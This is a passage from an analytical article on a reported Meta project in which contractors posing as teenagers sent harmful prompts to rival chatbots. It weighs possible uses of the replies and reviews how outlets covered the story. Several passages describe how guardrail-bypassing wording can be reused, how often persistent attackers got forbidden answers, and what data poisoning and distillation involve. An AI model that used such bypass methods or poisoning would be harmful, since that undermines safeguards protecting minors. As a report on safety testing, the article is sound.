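Covalen called the project "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" that delivered "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", according to The Next Web. Both "model comparison" and "compliance" could mean several things.

"Model comparison" could mean comparing Meta AI with its rivals, the three rivals with each other, or one chatbot with an earlier version of itself. Meta's usage suggests the first. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes tests of the model that ran Meta AI at the time and, under the heading "Model comparison", lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that Meta scored alongside it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on the next version, uses the heading in the same way. But the phrase about Cannes is Covalen's, and the outsourcing firm may not use the term as its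 client does.

"Compliance" is more ambiguous. To a lawyer it means obeying the law, but Meta's April report uses it in two other senses. A chatbot complies with Meta's policies if its answers follow them, and it complies with a harmful request if it does what the user asked. These senses are nearly opposite, since a chatbot that complies with a request for suicide methods breaks the policy. If Covalen meant either of these, "compliance" refers to what reviewers recorded about each reply and not to regulation.

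### Repairing guardrails

The most obvious safety use is finding prompts that Meta AI handles badly and a rival handles well. Suppose a child writes that a classmate has a gun. Meta AI might offer general advice about conflict at school, while Gemini tells the child to get away and alert an adult at once. Meta's staff could then write a rule requiring answers to such messages to begin with immediate safety steps.

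Meta could also learn from a rival's failures. Wording that gets past ChatGPT's guardrails may get past Meta AI's too, so Meta's engineers could add it to their own tests.

The evidence that Meta used the results to repair its own models is circumstantial. Meta was retraining its models on several of the same subjects by the end of August 2025, but no published document links the retraining to Cannes. Such repairs would mainly improve safety, though they would also make the chatbot easier to sell to parents.

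### Setting internal targets

There is better evidence that Meta could use the results to set targets for Meta AI. In its April report, Meta says it develops "internal risk thresholds informed by competitive benchmark systems". It measures the violation rate, the share of a chatbot's answers that break Meta's content policies, and Meta AI's rate must be below a set limit before release. Separate rules apply to users under 18, and Meta judges Meta AI's performance with those users by comparing it with other assistants that offer "a dedicated youth experience".

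Meta would have needed a way to test those youth products. For its main comparisons it reached rival models through programming interfaces, and the report says the results leave out any extra guardrails in the web and mobile versions. Covalen's dummy accounts would have let Meta test those versions. The dates also fit, since the contractors were still testing a week before the date on Meta's report.

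It is therefore reasonable to infer that Cannes supplied some of the youth comparison. However, the report's account of the benchmarking does not mention Cannes, Covalen or any of the youth products, and Meta may have had another source. The August 2025 round would have been a poor guide to rivals' products by the following spring, so the later testing is the more likely source.

If the inference is right, it suggests that Meta AI faced the same prompts as its rivals, which is the most useful fact still missing about Cannes. A threshold based on rivals' violation rates makes little sense unless Meta scores its own chatbot in the same way. The report also describes fixed test sets, automated judges that Meta checked against human ratings, and statistical tests of whether differences were real. Together these make a recognisable safety benchmark, though Meta published none of the scores.

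How much such a target protects teenagers depends on which rival Meta chooses to match. Suppose three rivals have violation rates of 2, 6 and 12 per cent. A threshold of 2 per cent would make Meta match the best of them, while 12 per cent would let it release a chatbot as bad as the worst. Meta has not said how it turns competitors' rates into a threshold. A company that is behind its rivals would improve under most versions of the rule, but one that is ahead could use it to justify lowering its standards.

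With only 100 prompts per chatbot, Meta AI would pass a rule of "not significantly worse than competitors" even if it broke the policy 10 times and a rival 5 times, but it would fail at the same rates with 1,000 prompts each. Meta also says it adjusts for making many comparisons at once, so it would need still more data to detect such a difference.

### Answering regulators

In its answers to the FTC's inquiry, Meta could have cited Cannes as proof that it tested seriously, or used the results to put its own failure rates in context. A violation rate of 8 per cent sounds less alarming if every competitor's is higher.

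European rules could create a similar use for the results. The Next Web points to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which both put pressure on platforms over the risks their systems pose to minors. But those laws mainly cover what a company does about its own service. Meta doesn't need ChatGPT's replies to show that Meta AI is safe for a 14-year-old, so rivals' data would be supporting material at most.

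None of the coverage mentions Meta giving the results to a regulator, but this is weak evidence that it didn't, because companies' answers to FTC orders of this kind are usually confidential. If Meta did share them, the FTC might have learned about dangerous answers that the other companies may not have found, and Meta would also have drawn the agency's attention to its competitors.

### Arguing in court that rivals do no better

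If parents sued Meta for negligence after Meta AI gave their child advice on self-harm, they would have to prove, among other things, that Meta failed to take reasonable care. Courts often look at industry custom to decide what was reasonable. If every chatbot company used similar safeguards, that would be some evidence that Meta's were adequate and that nobody yet knew how to build better ones at an acceptable cost. Replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI could help Meta show what safeguards its rivals used.

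Following industry custom is not a complete defence, because an entire industry can be careless. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges and cargoes of coal in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owner was not excused by the fact that most tugs lacked radios, since radios were cheap and would have brought the boats to shelter. A court could similarly find that all the chatbot companies should have done more to keep suicidal teenagers from getting instructions for harming themselves.

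The spreadsheets could also hurt Meta. If ChatGPT had pointed teenagers to a crisis line while Meta AI gave advice on methods of self-harm, the parents could use the comparison to show that a better answer was possible and that Meta knew it. American courts generally let each side demand relevant documents from the other, so Meta might have to hand over the unfavourable results too.

Meta's April report would make it even harder for the company to argue that it had met an agreed standard, because the report says there are "no industry-aligned best practices or content standards" for evaluating categories such as suicide and self-harm.

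Meta is not known to have compared its chatbots with rivals' in its teen-safety cases. The closest example is the New Mexico judge's reduction for other companies' share of the harm, which did not concern chatbots. New Mexico also brought consumer protection and public nuisance claims, where industry custom matters less directly than in negligence claims.

Meta had the August results throughout the trial and isn't reported to have used them, which is weak evidence that it didn't run the tests for use in court. The evidence is weak because chatbots were a small part of that case, and presenting the results would have revealed how Meta got them. Using the results in court would help Meta's legal position, but it would make teenagers safer only if it led Meta or its rivals to change something.

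### Publicity and lobbying

Proof that a competitor's chatbot had given a child dangerous advice would be valuable to Meta's public relations staff. The Substack commentary *21 Zuck Street* suggests that Meta could use such findings in marketing, hearings, regulatory comments and media stories. 爱范儿 similarly argues that a company gains leverage with the public, regulators and business partners if it can show that its rivals fail more easily. The incentive is plausible, but neither source has evidence that Meta acted on it.

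Meta could use the replies in lobbying. If lawmakers proposed strict rules only for companion chatbots, Meta might show that general assistants such as ChatGPT gave similar answers and argue that the rules should cover them too. That argument could be fair as well as self-serving, because the wider law could benefit children and Meta would benefit if its competitors were regulated too.

Meta publishes safety comparisons when it introduces a model, including some in which rivals do better. In the April report, Meta said its model refused 98.0 per cent of harmful biology requests in tests, compared with 95.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But persistent attackers got forbidden answers from Meta's model in 44.6 per cent of attempts, more often than from GPT-5.4 or Claude.

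The same report contains no figures on suicide, self-harm or young users. In it, Meta says it does not treat comparisons between companies on content safety as rankings of how safe their users are, because policies and testing methods differ. An advertisement that called Meta AI safer for teenagers than ChatGPT would contradict this. Meta also held the August results for ten months without any known public use, which is some evidence that publicity was not the main purpose. However, a private briefing to a journalist or a senator's office would leave little trace.

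Meta's July report, published ten days after WIRED's investigation, has no section on content safety or young users in its table of contents. The report focuses on a new version for outside developers, so the omission does not necessarily mean Meta is retreating from those topics. There is no sign that Cannes influenced the report's contents.

### Positioning the product

A chatbot company also has to make its product refuse enough requests to be safe, but not so many that users leave. Testing rivals would show Meta which requests their chatbots refused, and whether there was a gap in the market for one that was, say, stricter than Character.AI but less strict than Gemini.

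Meta has compared safety in this way for years. *Llama 2* (2023), on an earlier Meta model, reported that the model's chat versions broke safety rules about as often as competing models or less often, with ChatGPT among the next best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) added the false refusal rate, or how often a model refuses harmless requests. It said Meta aimed to keep both rates low for Llama 3, while some competitors were "more skewed towards one or the other". That comparison can help engineers make a model safer without making it useless, and help marketers describe a gap in the market.

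The Cannes spreadsheets would be an imperfect guide to that balance, because measuring false refusals requires harmless prompts and Covalen's workers mostly sent ones that a chatbot should refuse or handle with great care. A few were milder, and 爱范儿 quotes one from a supposed gamer who was too lazy to stop playing *Dota 2* when his girlfriend wanted to be intimate. Meta could learn something about a chatbot's tone, as well as its safety, from how it answers that prompt on a teenager's account. No document shows that Meta's product staff read the replies, so this use is also inferred from what the data could reveal.

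### Training on the replies

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, would be the most contentious use. It is an ordinary technique when a company applies it to its own models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta trained its Glimmer models by distilling Muse Spark, its larger proprietary system. The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. With text answers, the process runs as follows:

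1. The developer sends the teacher many prompts and records its answers.
2. It removes the answers that it doesn't want the student to learn.
3. It gives the student a prompt and has it predict the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word.
4. It adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the teacher's actual next token more probable.
5. It repeats this over all the examples and then tests the student on new prompts.

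The usual measure of error for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher used. If that probability is 0.1, the error is about 2.3, and if training raises it to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. Training reduces the average error across all tokens, so the student's answers gradually become more like the teacher's.

A company that owns the teacher model can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. Covalen's workers saw only finished replies, so Meta could have used Cannes only for the simpler method of training a student on the text.

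A spreadsheet of prompts and replies is already in the right form for the first step. Forty-five thousand examples would be far too few to pass on ChatGPT's general abilities, but they could change how a capable model answers teenagers' questions about drugs or suicide. Meta would have to filter the examples carefully, because the prompts were meant to draw out forbidden answers, and a model trained on every reply would learn the rival chatbots' failures along with their successes.

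Distilling rivals' models could both make Meta AI safer and give Meta a competitive advantage. It would also conflict with OpenAI's and Google's terms on building other models.

Meta could learn from the replies in several ways without doing this:

| Use of a rival's answer | What Meta would do | Does Meta's denial cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Have its model learn to reproduce the answer | Yes |
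| Writing rules | Have staff read the answer and decide what Meta AI should say | No |
| Choosing test cases | Put the prompts that defeated a rival to Meta AI | No |
| Grading | Score Meta AI's answer against the rival's | Only if the scores go into training |

The distinction is difficult to apply to grading. Developers often train a model by having an automated judge score its answers and rewarding the high-scoring ones. If the judge gave Meta AI more points for resembling ChatGPT, Meta AI would learn from ChatGPT without processing ChatGPT's text. Rewriting answers to match a rival's, as Google's contractors reportedly did for Bard, raises a similar problem, because a company that trained on the rewrites could say, more or less truthfully, that it had not trained on its rival's outputs.

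### Meta's denial and the contractor's worry

The outlets paraphrase Meta's denial instead of quoting it, and their versions differ. According to The Next Web, Meta said it does not use competitor benchmarking to train its AI models, which is a claim about its general practice. According to The Decoder, Meta said it did not use the replies it had collected, which is a claim about Cannes. Without Meta's original words, the difference supports few conclusions.

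Neither version rules out the other uses. Meta defends such testing as part of how companies improve their systems, which implies that the results affected its products somehow.

The contractor who worried that rivals' data was going into Meta's own systems had some reason to be suspicious. 爱范儿 reports that Covalen workers protesting against redundancies in May said they had trained the bots and were now being discarded. Smith (2025) describes contract workers, hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier, who read users' conversations with Meta's chatbots to help improve its AI. A worker who knew of such jobs might well assume that ChatGPT's replies were being used for the same purpose. But a reviewer would have needed the full text even just to score the replies, and the contractor is not reported to have seen any of it enter a training set.

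The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was training Avocado, a model then in development, with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. This makes the contractor's worry more plausible, since two of those companies were also targets of Cannes. It also weakens the worry, because all three models are free to download and Meta could have had them answer millions of prompts automatically instead of paying hundreds of people to copy replies by hand.

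The best support for the denial is Meta's statement in April that it keeps its evaluation sets out of training. Meta has a practical reason to do this, since training on a test inflates the score. But the statement is Meta's own, and it may not cover rivals' replies to the test sets.

The denial is probably true in its narrow sense, mostly because Meta had easier ways to get training data. Meta could support the denial by letting an independent auditor search its training sets for the text of the Cannes replies. The search would find copied answers but could easily miss any that staff had rewritten.

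## How did commentators describe the project in June and July 2026?

Nobody outside Meta is known to have seen how it used the replies, so commentators judged Cannes mostly by its methods and by what Meta stood to gain. Many objected to the fake accounts. They disagreed about whether Meta was looking into a real danger to teenagers, studying its competitors or trying to damage them.

WIRED did the original reporting. Rumman Chowdhury and two lawyers, who had read samples for the magazine, provided the expert comment. Over the following month, other outlets mostly published summaries or opinion, and some articles mixed the two.

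Summaries included different experts, which could affect a reader's impression. Chowdhury doubted that Cannes was standard practice, while the lawyers didn't think the prompts they saw were illegal. The Next Web reported both views. Ticong and 爱范儿 reported Chowdhury's criticism and the workers' fears of legal trouble but not the lawyers' view. The Decoder left out all three experts. Two plain summaries, ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors* in India and 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026) in China, gave Meta's defence and quoted none of its critics.

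### English-language commentary

In The Next Web on 30 June, Ana Maria Constantin framed the dispute as whether Meta was making chatbots safer or had disguised contractors as children to "mine its rivals" and then passed this off as a safety exercise. She was suspicious because of the project's scale, the disguise, the subject matter and the expensive race among AI companies for users. She added that Meta had restricted its engineers' use of rivals' coding tools. The restriction shows that Meta is wary of its competitors but doesn't explain why it tested their chatbots.

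Constantin attributes the harsher account to Meta's "critics", but the critics she quotes don't go that far. In the quotes, neither Chowdhury nor the contractor who worried about taking rivals' data claims to know what Meta did with the replies. Constantin's remark that safety testing and competitive intelligence "can start to blur" is better supported than her conclusion that both readings "cannot be true".

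She also wrote that "the documents are out" and "the regulators are circling". WIRED described the documents, but the public can't read them in full. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission inquiry she mentions began nine months before the story. She names no regulator that was investigating Cannes itself.

Ticong, whose article appeared on the same day, came closest to defending the project. She reasoned that if Meta AI gave better answers, fewer young people would get unsafe guidance at a vulnerable moment. But she thought the secrecy, the fake accounts and the provocative prompts had "created a guardrail problem" of their own. Her criticism is better supported than the benefit she described, because the fake accounts are well documented, whereas nobody has shown that Cannes improved any of Meta AI's answers.

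An undated article in The Decoder put more weight on the danger to teenagers than on the rivalry between companies. It argued that the problem "goes beyond Meta" and had probably prompted the testing. It cited a report by Internet Matters, a British organisation, which found that 64 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58 per cent said they used them despite a minimum age of 13. The article also described three deaths or lawsuits linked to chatbots, though one involved a 23-year-old.

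These figures support part of Meta's case. One Cannes prompt was written in the voice of a fifth-grader, normally aged 10 or 11, and the British report suggests that many children of that age talk to chatbots. But the figures can't establish why Meta ordered the tests, because they could also interest a product strategist looking for future customers.

IBTimes UK published *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* (2026) on 6 July under the labels "Technology" and "Opinion". Its writer, Vinay Patel, treated Cannes as an example of Silicon Valley's "competitive tactics". Meta competes with the companies it tested, but "tactics" implies that it was seeking an advantage over them, which the known documents don't establish.

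The article's subheading makes a more serious charge, attributed to "ethics experts", that Cannes is an anticompetitive practice wrapped in a "safety cover-up". The fuller reports name only one such expert, Chowdhury, and her phrase was "convenient cover", which means a pretext rather than an attempt to hide wrongdoing. The full headline also puts cannibalism alongside self-harm. 爱范儿 mentions a prompt about eating a neighbour's child, but no outlet reports how common such prompts were.

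The undated Substack post *21 Zuck Street* developed the competitive argument most fully. It argues that every AI company wants to know which rivals refuse too much, which refuse too little and which would look worse in a lawsuit, so safety results are "strategically useful" even when they are accurate. The post adds that Meta is not a neutral authority on children's safety. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had investigated both Meta and Character.AI over concerns that children could mistake their chatbots for therapists.

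The point about incentives is sound, but it applies to any company that tests a competitor, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other openly. It doesn't show that Meta used Cannes as a weapon. The post also claims that Covalen's phrase about datasets for "model comparison and compliance" revealed the project's ambition. But Covalen called the same work "AI safety benchmarking", so Meta could quote the document in its defence.

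*21 Zuck Street* still concedes to Meta that someone should test how chatbots treat teenagers, and that having adults pose as teenagers may be safer than exposing real ones. It calls for "better rules for testing, rather than less testing", including safe harbours, disclosure norms, limits on fake identities and special rules for scenarios involving minors. It also calls for a clearer line between auditing a chatbot's safety and harvesting its output.

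That line would be the hardest to draw, because an auditor also has to collect the output. The limits on fake identities would also need an exception for the kind of test the post accepts as safer for children.

### Coverage in other languages

Some headlines expressed doubt through punctuation. On 30 June, the Taiwanese outlet TechNews published *未經授權的「安全測試」？* (2026), which translates as "Unauthorised 'safety testing'?" "Unauthorised" is accurate, since Meta did not have the companies' permission. The quotation marks around "safety testing" may signal disbelief, or they may only show that the description was Meta's.

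Baba Aissa's 30 June headline in the French publication Numerama also put "AI safety benchmarks" in quotation marks. The phrase is very close to Covalen's own wording, so the marks may simply indicate a quotation. The article's introduction connected the project with the race to train language models, but Meta denies using the results for training.

爱范儿 went much further on 2 July, asking whether Meta, unable to build good models itself, was smearing other companies' models by constantly probing them. The known facts don't support the charge. Smearing rivals would have meant sharing their chatbots' replies with others, and Meta is not known to have published or leaked any. It had even published safety comparisons in which rivals did better.

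The Chinese commentary also suggested, without offering evidence, that some of the absurd chatbot conversations people share online as jokes came from a competitor's tests. In one of its examples, a hungry user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat and the chatbot says of course. The reports on Cannes describe workers copying replies into spreadsheets, not posting them on social media.

爱范儿 makes a stronger case in its wider complaint that the public has no good way to learn which chatbots are safe if AI companies run the safety tests, interpret the results and use them against each other. It also objects that outsourcing lets everyone in the chain claim responsibility for only a small part. Cannes fits that description fairly well, since Meta answered only in general terms and Covalen did not answer WIRED at all.

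On 9 July, the Chinese business magazine 经理人杂志 accused Meta of poisoning its competitors. Its headline, *Meta被曝投毒AI竞争对手，伪装未成年人发送4.5万条高危诱导* (2026), uses *tóudú* (投毒), the ordinary Chinese word for putting poison in something. In AI, data poisoning means deliberately adding harmful examples to a model's training data so that it learns to behave badly.

Nothing known about Cannes amounts to poisoning. Asking ChatGPT a question does not change the model. OpenAI would first have to add the conversation to its training data, and even then the question alone would not teach ChatGPT a dangerous answer. A poisoner would also try to supply bad answers, or perhaps mark the chatbot's worst replies as good ones. 经理人杂志 describes only risky questions, sensitive images and material in languages other than English. If some of the conversations ended up in a rival's training data, that would be carelessness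 by Meta rather than poisoning. The magazine may have meant the word figuratively, though readers of an article about AI could easily take it literally.

These articles are too few to show how opinion differed between countries. The Chinese website that carried 爱范儿's attack had published 凤凰网科技's neutral summary two days earlier, with Meta's denial about training in bold type. The English-language *21 Zuck Street* called safety testing a weapon, as 爱范儿 did. An article's tone seems to have depended more on whether the writer was summarising or arguing than on where it appeared.

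### One investigation, many articles

Coverage of Cannes appeared in at least five languages, but it was based on WIRED's reporting, sometimes indirectly. 经理人杂志 credits its item to a Chinese technology site, 快科技, and the item cites a report by Tencent's technology news service, which had cited WIRED. *21 Zuck Street* lists The Next Web, eWeek and The Decoder as references, all of which relied on WIRED. The Next Web, Ticong and ThePrint also took Meta's defence from its spokesperson's comments to WIRED.

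Outlets that retold the story also introduced errors. WIRED's examples included a prompt about a fifth-grader, a classmate and a gun. ThePrint wrote that the classmate is holding the fifth-grader at gunpoint, while 凤凰网科技 wrote that someone has put a gun to the classmate's mouth. 爱范儿's wording could mean that the classmate is pointing the gun at their own mouth. An attack and a possible suicide call for different advice, so readers need the original prompt to judge what a good answer would have been.

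Monitor's *Meta najela ljudi, ki so se pretvarjali, da so otroci*, a Slovenian article of 1 July, also changed two of the basic figures. The table compares these and other changes with the fuller reports.

| Subject | Changed version | Fuller reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | "More than a hundred" (Monitor) | Hundreds |
| Time taken by the 45,000 prompts | A single month (Monitor) | Unknown; the round ended in August 2025 |
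| The rivals' view | All of them found violations (经理人杂志) | Character.AI alleged a violation, OpenAI was looking into it and Google could not tell |
| What Meta called normal | Creating fake teenage accounts (promotional text for Baba Aissa's article) | Testing and benchmarking chatbot responses |

Monitor's changes make little difference to the argument about Meta's purpose. The claim that all the rivals found violations is more misleading, because only one company complained.

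### Did Meta deny using fake accounts?

On 28 July, the Italian news aggregator Zazoom reported in *Meta accusata di aver usato falsi profili di adolescenti* (2026) that Meta had denied the accusations and maintained that it did not use fake accounts for this purpose. This looked like a new development because, if Zazoom's summary were accurate, Meta would have been contradicting the central fact in WIRED's investigation a month after defending the project.

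Zazoom's summary is almost certainly wrong about the denial. The extract below it, from the Italian site Screenworld, retells WIRED's story and contains no denial. The headline says only that the company "defends itself", which Zazoom may have misread as a denial. The Next Web says Meta "does not deny the work", and none of the other reports mentions a later statement. The summary also says the affair raises questions about the use of minors' data, although the teenagers were invented.

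The promotional text for Baba Aissa's article contains the opposite error. It describes Meta as calling fake teenage accounts perfectly ordinary, but Meta's quoted statement doesn't mention them.

### Who was missing from the coverage

The Next Web, Ticong, The Decoder, ThePrint, 凤凰网科技 and 爱范儿 quote no child-safety group, public official or Irish union representative about Cannes. Chowdhury is the only AI specialist they quote, and nobody outside Meta defends the project outright. The groups they don't quote may still have had concerns or commented elsewhere, as journalists summarising another magazine's investigation may not have asked them.

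Child-safety groups and the union were absent from the commentary. A child-safety group could have said whether the prompts resembled what troubled teenagers write, and the union might have known what training and counselling Covalen gave the testers.

An RMIT newsletter of 31 July, about the people who moderate content and train AI, was the closest thing to comment on the workers' side. It mentioned the job cuts in Dublin but not Cannes. It argued that companies that benefit from such distressing work must support the people who do it, which could mean bringing more of the jobs in-house. If Meta had employed the Cannes testers itself, it would have been directly responsible for their support.
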